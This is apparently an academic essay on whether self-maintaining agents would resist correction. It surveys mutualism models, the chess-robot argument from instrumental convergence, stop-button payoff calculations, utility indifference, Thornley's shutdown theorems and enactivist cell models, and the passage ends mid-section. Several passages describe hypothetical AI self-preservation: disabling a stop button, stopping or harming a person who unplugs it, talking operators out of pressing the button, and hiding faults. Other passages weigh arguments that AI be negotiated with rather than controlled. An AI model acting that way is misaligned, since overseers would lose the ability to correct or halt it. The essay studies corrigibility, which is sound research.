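If an agent cares for people because it needs them, it may stop caring when it no longer needs them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a version of this objection. Humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI keeping 1 − x. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive at least x̄, the share that sustains the labour and institutions it relies on. Below that, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of its full level, where θ is 0 if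 the AI depends on people completely and 1 if it does not depend on them at all.

An AI with no concern for people would compare what it gets in each case. If it leaves humans a sufficient share, its output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If it takes everything, its output is κθ. Sharing is worthwhile for the AI only while x is less than 1 − θ. Humans benefit only if their share exceeds x_h, the share that would leave them exactly as well off as they were before AI. A division that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

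θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability κ cancels out, so a more capable AI is not automatically a worse partner. The danger is that greater capability will make the AI more independent. In Mohseni's formulas, x_h equals one half if AI doubles the productivity of the resources that humans hold. If x̄ is no larger than one half, trade no longer benefits both sides once the AI can achieve half as much without people as with them.

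In biology, a mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both. Mohseni applies the term to partnerships between humans and AI. An exchange mutualism would benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about humans at all, while a care mutualism depends on the AI's concern for them. Mohseni cites biological research showing that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

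Christov-Moore and colleagues can use this distinction to reply. Their argument about useful partners supports only exchange, but their argument about the boundary of the self is meant to support care. Grown children often look after parents they no longer depend on, and a self-maintaining agent might do the same for people. But this is uncertain, because the boundary depends on close coordination, and an agent that no longer needed people might coordinate with them less. Mohseni adds that if AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, care will last only while something reliably penalises the uncaring variants.

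The objection has weak points too. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Mohseni also mentions Barnett's 2024 argument that an AI with no need of people has less reason to harm them.

Dependence may not be enough even while it lasts. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model competition between lineages of AI systems. A lineage that helps people gives up some growth, while a thriving human population benefits all the lineages, including those that didn't help. Systems in the same lineage share infrastructure and may all fail at once, so helping can still benefit a lineage if people restore the helpful ones first.

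This can break down if lineages develop their own means of recovery or if people stop checking who deserves to be restored. People may stop because checking burdens those who do it, while others share the benefit. Still, dependence itself offers some protection in Lo and Zhao's model, where AI systems that cannot restore themselves never drive the human population to zero because human decline weakens the AI too.

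Engineers could respond by deliberately keeping a self-maintaining machine dependent, for example by ensuring that it could never make some part it needed. That would answer the objection that its dependence could end, but the safety would then come from people's control over the machine, and the argument would no longer rely on the machine's care for them.

### Compatibility in place of obedience

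In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) centre their view of alignment on dependence. They run language-model agents that have limited budgets and count as dead when the money runs out. They suggest understanding alignment as "compatibility among persistence conditions" instead of obedience to imposed constraints. Persistence conditions are what a system needs to keep existing.

Bees need nectar and many flowering plants need insects to carry their pollen, so each helps the other survive without controlling it. Masumori and colleagues use the term "enabling relations" for links like these, through which a system's persistence depends on others. For their agents, these include budgets, online platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents. They say an agent that fits into such a network has "embeddability", a concept they credit to a separate paper by Masumori, *Autonomy,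 Agency, and Alignment through Enabling Relations across Scales* (2026).

If human oversight helps keep an agent going, an agent that undermines its overseers endangers itself, so its drive to persist gives it a reason to cooperate rather than resist. Masumori and colleagues have not seen their agents try to escape containment on their own initiative, but they say this does not guarantee safety, because people control the agents' resources and can halt any of them.

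Compatibility is a weaker requirement than corrigibility, however, because a compatible agent could refuse a new task, much as an employee may turn down a transfer and keep the job. It could also hide a fault from its overseers if admitting it would lose their support, although Soares and colleagues rule out such deception for a corrigible agent. Compatibility also gives an agent no reason to agree to permanent shutdown, since that would end its persistence. Overseers are most likely to want a shutdown when their arrangement with the agent has already gone wrong.

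Some writers openly accept the weaker requirement. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that autonomy inherently resists control but is not inherently hostile, and concludes that people will have to negotiate with advanced AI. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a social contract between people and AI systems. The paper asks readers to imagine waking up to find that their designers will destroy them unless they adopt the designers' values. Most people would feel mistrust, and those with different values would have a reason to hide them. Those who think autonomy is compatible with correction could therefore reply that demanding complete obedience may produce only a pretence of it, whereas an agent that is free to refuse can at least refuse openly. Sekatskaya concedes that alignment is far harder without control.

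A contract also depends on bargaining power, so it would protect people only while they had something to bargain with. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this may be less than they had before AI existed. Both sides could then accept a peaceful agreement that leaves people worse off than if they had never encountered AI.

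The choice between compatibility and obedience also leaves out corrigibility, which differs from both. A corrigible agent might refuse a user's dangerous request and still not resist when its overseers switch it off. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) distinguishes corrigibility from obedience. It argues that obedience is not enough, partly because people may trust machines too much and hand their judgement over to them. But it holds that a useful advanced system must remain open to interruption and modification, and must not work against correction.

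Engineers could add that requirement without contradicting the idea of compatibility, but an agent would then accept being stopped because of what it had learned, not because it depended on people.

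## The case that resistance comes from having goals, with or without self-maintenance

Most of the writers discussed so far use self-maintenance to explain why an agent would resist or accept correction. Another argument, from AI researchers and philosophers, starts from goals. An agent with a goal is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being stopped even if it has no metabolism and no interest in its own existence.

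### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a person to keep trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. This is instrumental self-preservation without self-maintenance, since the robot doesn't rebuild its own parts and a power cut would leave it intact.

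The robot would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play both chess and checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system that expects its opponents to destroy it may agree to a change that preserves some of its goals, much as a criminal may agree to rehabilitation to stay out of prison.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) finds the word misleading, because we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although most have good reason to do it. Instrumental self-preservation is similar. The agent works out that it needs to keep running, and if circumstances change so that it no longer needs to, the reason disappears.

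Bostrom generalises the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these aims if the agent's goal extends some way into the future. Bostrom says that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that in many situations it would still care about surviving as a means to its goals.

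Keeping the same final goals is another of these aims, and Bostrom considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can move to another machine or make an exact copy of itself, so it may have no reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its present goal. But an agent sometimes has a reason to change its own goals, for example if potential partners won't deal with it until they can see that it is committed to keeping its promises.

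The chess robot has more reason to resist a new goal than permanent shutdown, whereas the argument from self-maintenance was stronger for shutdown. The robot could accept permanent shutdown if an equally good copy took over its games, but a new goal would defeat its purpose even if the machine ran for centuries. It would also resist redirection whenever the new instruction would make it win fewer games, unless following instructions was part of its goal.

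### What a payment for stopping can do

Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task, which is worth 10 to it. Its operators have a 0.2 probability of pressing a stop button before it finishes, in which case it gets nothing. It can disable the button, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1.

Allow the button: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button. Now suppose that its programmers change its utility function so that being stopped is also worth 10. Leaving the button enabled then yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, which is better than the 9 from disabling it, so the agent complies.

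Next, suppose the agent also places an extra value of 10 on continuing to run for its own sake. Carrying on is now worth 20, while stopping is still worth 10.

Allow the button: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18

Disable the button: 20 − 1 = 19

The agent resists again, and goes on resisting until the payment reflects the value it places on running as well as the value of the task. In general, let V be the value of carrying on, s the payment for stopping, p the probability that the operators press the button, and c the cost of disabling it. Allowing the button yields (1 − p)V + ps and disabling it yields V − c, so the agent disables the button when

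p(V − s) > c

If V is 20 and disabling the button costs 1, any payment above 15 is enough. If disabling it cost almost nothing, the programmers would have to pay almost the full 20.

The formula includes the size of V but not its source. An agent that values its task at 10 and its survival at 10 makes the same choice as one that values its task at 20 and its survival at 0. Making survival a final goal therefore strengthens the incentive to resist without changing how it works. For the same reason, seeing an agent disable its stop button would not show that it valued its own existence.

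A defender of biological autonomy could object that the calculation treats survival as a good that enough of something else can replace. On the view that Weber and Varela take from Jonas, things are good or bad for an organism only because it has to keep itself going. If so, a reward for ceasing to exist would benefit nobody, since the organism would be gone. This objection is an inference from their view, as they do not discuss such rewards.

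The objection is not decisive in that form, because people work and make sacrifices for things that will happen after their deaths. A more persuasive form is that compensation works on the agent in the example only because programmers can assign any number to "stopped". If an organism's basic norm comes from how it is organised, there is no such number to edit, and an overseer can only offer it things it already values.

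Many animals take avoidable risks of death in order to mate. A creature that ranked survival above everything else would never take such a risk for any other benefit. The defender might also appeal to that ranking to explain resistance, since no finite reward could then match survival, but the ranking doesn't fit how these animals behave.

### Utility indifference

The reward for being shut down can also be too high. Suppose the programmers give the reward of 20 to the original agent, which cares only about its task. Leaving the button alone yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. If the agent can press the button itself with a penalty of 1, it gets 19, so it shuts itself down instead of doing any work. The same reward can make one agent comply and another seek shutdown, so the programmers need to know what the agent values to choose the right reward.

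Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If the reward for a press is low enough, the agent will make a press less likely even when doing so sets back its other goals. If the reward is high enough, it will make a press more likely even at the expense of those goals. An agent that wanted to be stopped but could not reach its button might even do harm on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

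A fixed payment can also become outdated. An agent that is indifferent between working and stopping may win a lottery and then have more to lose by stopping. Utility indifference is a method for keeping the two options equally valuable to the agent as circumstances change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduces it with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, but it would lose that reason if it were indifferent to the explosion.

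Soares and colleagues write the programmers' imperfect attempt at a normal goal as U_N and a goal that rewards shutting down as U_S. The agent follows U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it follows U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for the expected value. The first term gives the agent what it expected to gain by continuing, and the second subtracts what it expected to gain from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, whatever it does first.

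With this method, the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, and it will not give up any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. Until the press, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes the programmers will never press the button.

That last result also causes the problem. If the agent were writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it could make the machinery halt safely when the programmers press the shutdown button. But it plans as if they won't press the button, so it would give up any amount of safety on shutdown for any gain in its normal work.

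The agent also has a reason to have the button pressed when things go badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

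Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but that the machinery problem will be harder to fix. They conclude that utility indifference does not make an agent corrigible. None of their agents maintains itself, so a system can be hard to correct for reasons unrelated to biology.

### Thornley's three theorems

These results concern agents that maximise expected utility, and they leave open whether other kinds of agent avoid the problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The theorems concern an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if it ranks the first at least as high.

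| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has | First, Second, Third |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to assess its present options | First |
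| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button if everything else is the same | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | First |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other | Second, Third |
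| Pareto Indifference | It ranks two futures equally if they match in how far it achieves its goals at each step and in when shutdown comes | Third |
| Patience | In the cases concerned, it will give up something now for enough later, and will refuse a gain now that costs too much later | Third |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and whose choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent meets the six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the future without one, and to cause a press when it prefers the future with one.

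This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows that agents can seldom lack a preference. If an agent has no preference between X and Y, then under the theorem's three conditions, anything it ranks above X must also rank above Y, and anything it ranks below X must also rank below Y.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long, and in either it may discover zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and may have a reason to interfere with the button.

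According to the Third Theorem, whenever an agent that meets the conditions is patient, it will accept a worse result early on either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. More patient agents will give up more, so the time that interfering with the button takes from the task may not deter them.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it is shut down immediately or after a step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts at the first and being shut down. So it will give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown at the second step. Thornley points out that making the agent impatient, the obvious remedy, would make it less useful because most worthwhile work takes time.

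The theorems do not prove that every useful agent will resist, because an agent might not meet all of their conditions. Thornley wants to find out which conditions designers could safely drop. Utility indifference drops Option Set Independence, but has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley was also exploring agents without Completeness, which can have two options that they neither rank nor consider equal. A person, for example, may be unable to choose between two careers even after one employer offers slightly more money. An agent that was undecided in this way between running for a short time and running for a long time might not try to affect whether its shutdown button is pressed.

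This possibility matters for the objection that nothing could compensate an organism for ceasing to exist. If the objection means that survival always comes first, the organism has a strong reason to resist. But if it means that survival and other goods cannot be ranked against each other, the organism may have no preference for preventing shutdown. Deriving resistance from biological autonomy requires the first meaning.

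### An agent whose goal is to stop

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, but there are exceptions. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of such an agent, its designers would block it from shutting down until it had completed its tasks.

In one of their examples, designers worry that an agent will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and offer the agent access in return for work. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the dangerous ability triggers the shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire.

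They also think the goal of shutting down avoids a problem that affects harmless-looking goals, because the agent can't keep acting once it has shut down. An agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips may never be certain that it has done so, and may keep using resources to reduce its doubt.

The proposal also has difficulties. The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues predict for an agent rewarded too highly for shutdown, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. A small error in training might also produce an agent that cares about pressing the button, and that agent would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off.

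Even if everything worked, the agent would not be corrigible. It would welcome being stopped, but it would have a reason to resist an overseer who wanted to keep it running or give it a different goal. An agent's goal therefore affects both which corrections it resists and how strongly.

If the theory of biological autonomy is right, a cell could not have a goal like this as its basic norm.

### Boudry on natural selection

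The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the argument from instrumental reasoning. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for Human Progress, he traces the will to survive to natural selection. Evolution gave animals a changing set of goals, such as food, safety and status, that tended to help their ancestors reproduce. Animals usually have to be alive to reproduce, so staying alive became central to nearly everything they do. Boudry thinks we imagine that machines must be like them because, until recently, all the goal-directed agents we knew had evolved this way.

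Boudry's main example is a chess engine. It chooses moves that help it win, but no engine resists when somebody switches it off just before checkmate. Its goal covers one game, or even one move, whereas a person's goals persist from one situation to the next. Boudry thinks engineers should always give AI systems limited goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. They could also add a rule that reduces the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. He regards the reported resistance of language models to being replaced as role-play. In his 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he says the argument from instrumental convergence rests on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected.

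The evolutionary side of this case comes from Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, which responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection and will make them selfish. He noted that AI systems vary, that some do better than others, and that developers copy the features of the successful ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection can meet these conditions and still differ greatly from selection in the wild. Dog breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want, which may include docility. AI developers also choose which systems to keep, so competition between systems need not favour selfish ones.

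Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous and would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. They treat instrumental convergence as outside the paper's scope, so their argument could succeed completely without affecting Omohundro's.

### The reply from instrumental reasoning

Bostrom has already granted that a designed agent need not have a will to survive. Even if only natural selection produces such a will, an agent without one can still work out that it has to keep running to finish its task. The disagreement is over Boudry's stronger point, that designed systems need not have the persistent goals this reasoning requires.

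The chess engine is weak evidence on this question because the prediction concerns agents that know they can be shut down and can act to prevent it. Thornley discusses a similar program, MuZero, and notes that it has no information that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so it would shut down regardless of its goals. Likewise, an engine that evaluates only moves on a board can't choose to protect its power supply.

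Limiting how long a goal lasts would only partly help. In a discussion of the essay on Human Progress's newsletter site, one participant gave the counterexample of an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. Another replied that the drone must preserve itself until it gets there. Both have a point, because the drone does not value survival for its own sake, but until it reaches the target it has the same reason as the chess robot to avoid anyone who tries to stop it.

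Boudry's instruction to pursue a goal "only while you are running" could mean two things. If it means that the agent gets nothing once it stops, the earlier calculation applies, with 8 for allowing the button and 9 for disabling it, so the agent resists. If it means that the agent doesn't care whether it is running, it describes the property that Soares and colleagues tried to build with utility indifference. That property is easy to state in English, but their building-site and coin examples show how hard it is to write a goal that has it without creating new problems.

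The rule against resistance has a similar weakness. In the numerical example, it would make disabling the button much worse for the agent than letting it be pressed. But suppose the agent can talk its operators out of pressing the button, which also subtracts 1 and leaves 9, and the rule doesn't count this as resistance. The agent would then do that instead. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties of this kind encourage an agent to search for methods the definition missed. They compare adding penalties with trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

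Thornley also worries that an agent that learns in training to avoid several ways of blocking its button may acquire only narrow aversions to those ways, and no general aversion to blocking it. The agent's aversion might also hold during training but give way later, when it discovers an unusually good opportunity.

Boudry is still right that these arguments depend on assumptions about how agents work. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, accepts that the drives follow for most goals but says that showing AI systems in general would have them requires more assumptions. It suggests humans as possible counterexamples, since people do not maximise expected utility and seldom try to make themselves more rational. A machine with goals as loose and changeable as a person's might not defend them as the chess robot does. But developers want machines that carry out long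 tasks reliably, which requires goals that last at least until the work is finished.

Designers may also want a machine to protect itself to some extent. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger without showing fear. A machine with no self-preservation would suffer avoidable damage and never go for repairs, which would waste money. Fisher also asks why a machine would fear being turned off if it was confident that somebody would turn it on again. Such confidence would remove a fear of permanent loss, but a machine with a deadline would still have a reason to avoid the delay.

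### Whether resistance requires biological autonomy

Biological autonomy is not necessary for resistance if even one possible agent could resist correction without maintaining itself. The chess robot would be such an agent, if anyone could build it. It would need a goal that extends into the future, an understanding that people can switch it off, and a way to stop them. None of these requires it to produce its own parts.

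Thornley's argument doesn't depend on whether the robot has goals of its own. A follower of Jonas could object that it has none, because its purposes come from the people who made it. But it is enough for the argument that the robot acts as if it knew about the button and wanted to achieve something. If it disables its off switch, it has resisted its operators whether or not it truly wanted to win at chess.

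Resistance to correction does not require biological autonomy, because the robot's reason for resisting comes entirely from its goal. The biologists could still argue that only living things will ever be able to plan flexibly enough to outwit the people who control them. That claim is about which machines engineers can build, so it would need separate evidence, and it would not make self-maintenance part of the reason for resisting.

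## Whether self-production gives a system a drive to persist

A system can resist correction without maintaining itself, but self-maintenance might still be enough to produce resistance. It would be enough if a system that makes its own parts also had a drive to go on existing. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone does not give a system this drive. He is an enactivist, and enactivism, which grew out of Varela's later work, holds that an organism's own activity makes its surroundings meaningful to it. He was trying to repair that view rather than refute it.

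### The fall from the cliff

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either keeps the organisation by which it produces itself or loses it. When an animal falls off a cliff, its cells go on making their components, so its organisation stays intact until it hits the ground. By the standard of autopoiesis, the animal is as viable while falling as it was standing on the edge.

The definition of autopoiesis covers only whether a system's organisation exists now, not where its current state will lead. A system could therefore be autopoietic without being able to detect that it was heading for destruction. It might survive many disturbances because it was robust, as a boat with a heavy keel stays upright in a squall with nobody at the helm.

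This is a problem for Weber and Varela's claim that self-production is already a form of self-interest. For a system to have an interest, some things must be better or worse for it while it is alive, and if only the loss of organisation counts, everything short of death is equally good. Di Paolo agrees with them that self-production sets a norm, which is to keep the system going and distinct from its surroundings. But he thinks a system needs something more before it can treat events as good or bad by that norm.

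### What adaptivity adds

Di Paolo adds adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate, in some circumstances, its own states and its relation to the environment. When an adaptive system comes close enough to the boundary of viability, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and weakens or reverses the dangerous ones before it crosses. For example, a person who gets cold starts to shiver long before the cold could kill them. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, consider Di Paolo's definition perhaps the most complete one available.

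Adaptivity comes close to being a drive, since it produces activity that keeps the system in existence. But the definition requires this activity only in some circumstances, and a set of separate responses, each to one kind of danger, would satisfy it. The human body, for example, breathes harder when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. It has no such response to carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell and which can make them unconscious before they notice anything wrong. People buy alarms only because they have learned about the gas.

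So minimal adaptivity is a drive only in a weak sense. The argument that self-maintenance leads a system to resist correction depends on a more general aim, one that also covers dangers neither the system nor its ancestors have met, such as a person about to switch it off.

### Purposes as an observer's description

Maturana and Varela (1980) argue in *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, a chapter of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, that biologists can do without even teleonomy, the apparent goal-directedness of organisms. In their view, an organism's purposes are part of an observer's description of it. Maturana kept this view, but Varela later gave it up.

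Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, side with Maturana against the enactivists. They point out that nobody thinks a candle flame consumes wax to preserve itself, and ask what makes a bacterium different.

The fact that organisms determine their own responses is no reason to expect them to resist correction if every machine does so too. The enactivist Evan Thompson contrasts a living cell, which governs itself, with a bank machine, which people control from outside. But Maturana, who was not writing about correction by overseers, had already argued that the structure of any physical system determines how it responds. Someone who presses a button on a tape recorder triggers the music but does not specify what happens inside the machine. In this sense, nobody can instruct a tape recorder or a bacterium.

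Thompson also appeals to the loop between sensing and moving in organisms. A bacterium's swimming affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it swims. He thinks this loop helps give the bacterium a point of view from which sugar is food. Villalobos and Ward reply that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer can describe the loop as beginning with a sensation and ending with a movement, or the reverse, and neither description is more accurate. The water around the bacterium is also part of the loop, because each movement changes what the bacterium meets next. Nothing in the loop singles out the water, or the sugar in it, as what the rest of the loop is directed at.

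The fact that bacteria respond to some things and ignore others does not show that they have purposes either. A flame is also selective, since it needs oxygen and does not use argon, but oxygen has no value for the flame. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither circularity nor selectivity gives a system purposes, and that enactivists have to explain why the two together would.

An enactivist could reply that the argument should start from the production of components, as Weber and Varela do, rather than from the loop of sensing and moving. In production the dependence runs one way, since the bacterium needs sugar to exist but the sugar does not need the bacterium. This gives an observer a reason to treat the bacterium as the part with something at stake. But a flame also depends on oxygen that does not depend on it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, distinguishes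 the bacterium from the flame by closure of constraints, which a candle flame lacks because it does not make its wick.

Adaptivity separates living systems from flames more clearly, because a flame does nothing to find more oxygen when its supply runs low. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but do not examine it, and they leave open whether something other than circular organisation could justify talk of purposes. Their argument is therefore strong against the claim that self-production alone gives a system a drive to persist, but much weaker against the claim that adaptivity does.

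Maturana could still say that a bacterium turning towards sugar is only a mechanism, which observers describe as a search. As with Omohundro's chess robot, an overseer doesn't need to settle whether the purpose is real.

### Whether a cell can make a mistake

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo concede more than Maturana does. They accept that a cell's behaviour is rich enough to count as goal-directed and can succeed or fail. But they deny that a cell follows norms, because they think enactivists confuse norms with dispositions.

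Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, even while it is dry. Heras-Escribano and colleagues give the example of Manolo, who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. He stops after his doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a chronic lung disease. He still has the disposition, but a norm now keeps him from acting on it. They ask what could play the doctor's part for a bacterium, which has only its dispositions.

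Heras-Escribano and colleagues take their main argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has done many small sums correctly is asked for 1000 + 2 and answers 1004. He says he is following the same rule as before, which he took to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. All his answers fit that rule. If his own interpretation were the only standard, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and the word "right" would mean nothing. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms require a community that corrects its members. They add that when a cell dies, nobody can say whether it behaved wrongly or its surroundings were hostile.

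Barandiaran does not discuss their paper but offers a way to assign the fault. Suppose a cell is starving. A biologist can change one trait at a time in a model of the cell, within the limits of the cell's physical structure. If taking in food faster through its membrane would have saved the cell, the uptake was at fault. If uptake was already at its maximum but faster swimming would have saved the cell, the swimming was at fault. If no feasible change would have helped, the surroundings were at fault.

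This answers the point about hostile surroundings but not the one about the pupil. The biologist tells success from failure, and the cell may be unable to. The two sides disagree partly about the word "norm". Barandiaran uses it for a standard that a system can fall short of, while Heras-Escribano and colleagues use it for one that the system could also recognise.

In their stronger meaning, an agent can have norms only because others have corrected it. If that is right, every agent with norms must at some time have been open to correction, though they do not draw this conclusion. Norms would then be a poor explanation of resistance to correction, although an agent that accepted correction while it was learning might refuse it later.

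In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett raises a different objection, that biological norms are too limited. As enactivists define them, they only rule out states in which the system could not survive, and do not rank the states that remain. Barrett argues that adaptivity doesn't change this, because an adaptive system acts only to restore itself, and any improvement in its organisation is luck. He doubts that such norms could ever account for creativity or enjoyment.

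Barrett considers it a defect that such a norm only rules out fatal states, but this is good news for an overseer. The norm gives a system no reason to prefer one safe way of living to another, so it gives no reason to prefer a life that the system directs itself to an equally safe one that somebody else directs. Even if self-production brought a drive to survive, a drive to be independent would not follow. Barandiaran seems content with norms that set a minimum. He notes that an animal may eat more than its body needs, but that the norm requires only enough to keep it alive.

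### A model cell in search of food

Barandiaran and Egbert built a mathematical model to show what it means for a system to follow norms that it sets itself. They objected that earlier models usually drew a sharp boundary around the viable states, so a system was either fine or dead and could not make a mistake and recover from it. They also objected that most models of behaviour assumed this boundary instead of deriving it from the system's own chemistry.

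Their model cell contains one kind of self-producing material, A, and takes in one kind of food, F. Two units of A and one of F combine to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. Writing [A] and [F] for the concentrations, and using the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the amount of A changes as follows:

d[A]/dt = −0.45[A]³/6 + [F][A]²/2 − [A]

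The first term is the backward reaction, the second is growth and the third is decay. With [F] fixed at 1.4, the cell has a stable living state at [A] = 7.57 and a threshold at about 1.76. If [A] is above the threshold, the cell grows or shrinks towards the living state. If [A] is below it, decay outpaces growth until [A] reaches zero and the cell dies. When [F] is less than about 1.1, the cell has no living state, however much A it starts with.

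Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the cell's possible conditions into regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if its surroundings do not change.
- In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless [F] rises in time.
- In the terminal region, it is alive but nothing can save it, because [F] can't rise fast enough. The membrane, for instance, may let food through only at a limited rate.

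Most of these boundaries follow from the cell's own reactions, though the edge of the terminal region also depends on how fast food can enter. The falling animal belongs in the precarious region, which contains systems that are intact but on course for destruction.

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert then work out the smallest steady increase in [F] that would return the cell to viability in time. They call the set of these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs only a slow increase because it has time, while a cell short of both needs a fast one. Behaviour follows the norm if its effect correlates positively with the field, so a cell can follow the norm well, badly or not at all while still alive.

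To test this, they let the cell swim across a surface where food was most concentrated at one point. It steered by changes in the food level, as a real bacterium does, with a small random error in each reading. In three sample runs from different distances, one cell stayed alive without trouble. Another started in the precarious region, wandered the wrong way, reached safety, left it again and finally returned. The third eventually moved towards the food, but too slowly, and died.

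If "wrong" means acting against the normative field, the second cell was wrong while still alive. The third cell did the right thing, but not enough of it.

Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the cell follows its norm "blindly". It responds to [F] and has no access to [A], so it would swim the same way whether well fed or starving. They hold that norms in general are not mechanisms and have no causal effect. A norm describes what would have to happen for the system to survive, and nothing in the system's present state needs to correspond to it. They also say that the model is too simple to count as an agent.

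Barandiaran defends this view of norms in his later paper. He compares them to what Kant called conditions of possibility, the things that must hold if something is to exist at all. Honesty, for example, is a condition of communication, because people could not communicate if everybody lied all the time. A cell's norms are real on this account because the cell would not exist if its parts had not met them. The norms then explain why the cell exists, but not what will make it act the next time it is in danger. The step from having norms to acting on them, which was treated as small in the argument for resistance, is a large one on Barandiaran and Egbert's account because it requires a mechanism.

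The later paper adds that a cell might burst if it took in too much food. If the bursting point were low enough, there would be no viable region, and the cell would have to keep moving back and forth between too much food and too little. An overseer could safely interrupt the activity of a cell in a viable region, but any long interruption would kill a cell without one.

### A simpler model of two corrections

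A simpler equation, used here only as an illustration, shows which corrections would be bad for such a system. Let x be the amount of material the system has made of itself and F its food supply:

dx/dt = F·x²/(1 + x²) − x

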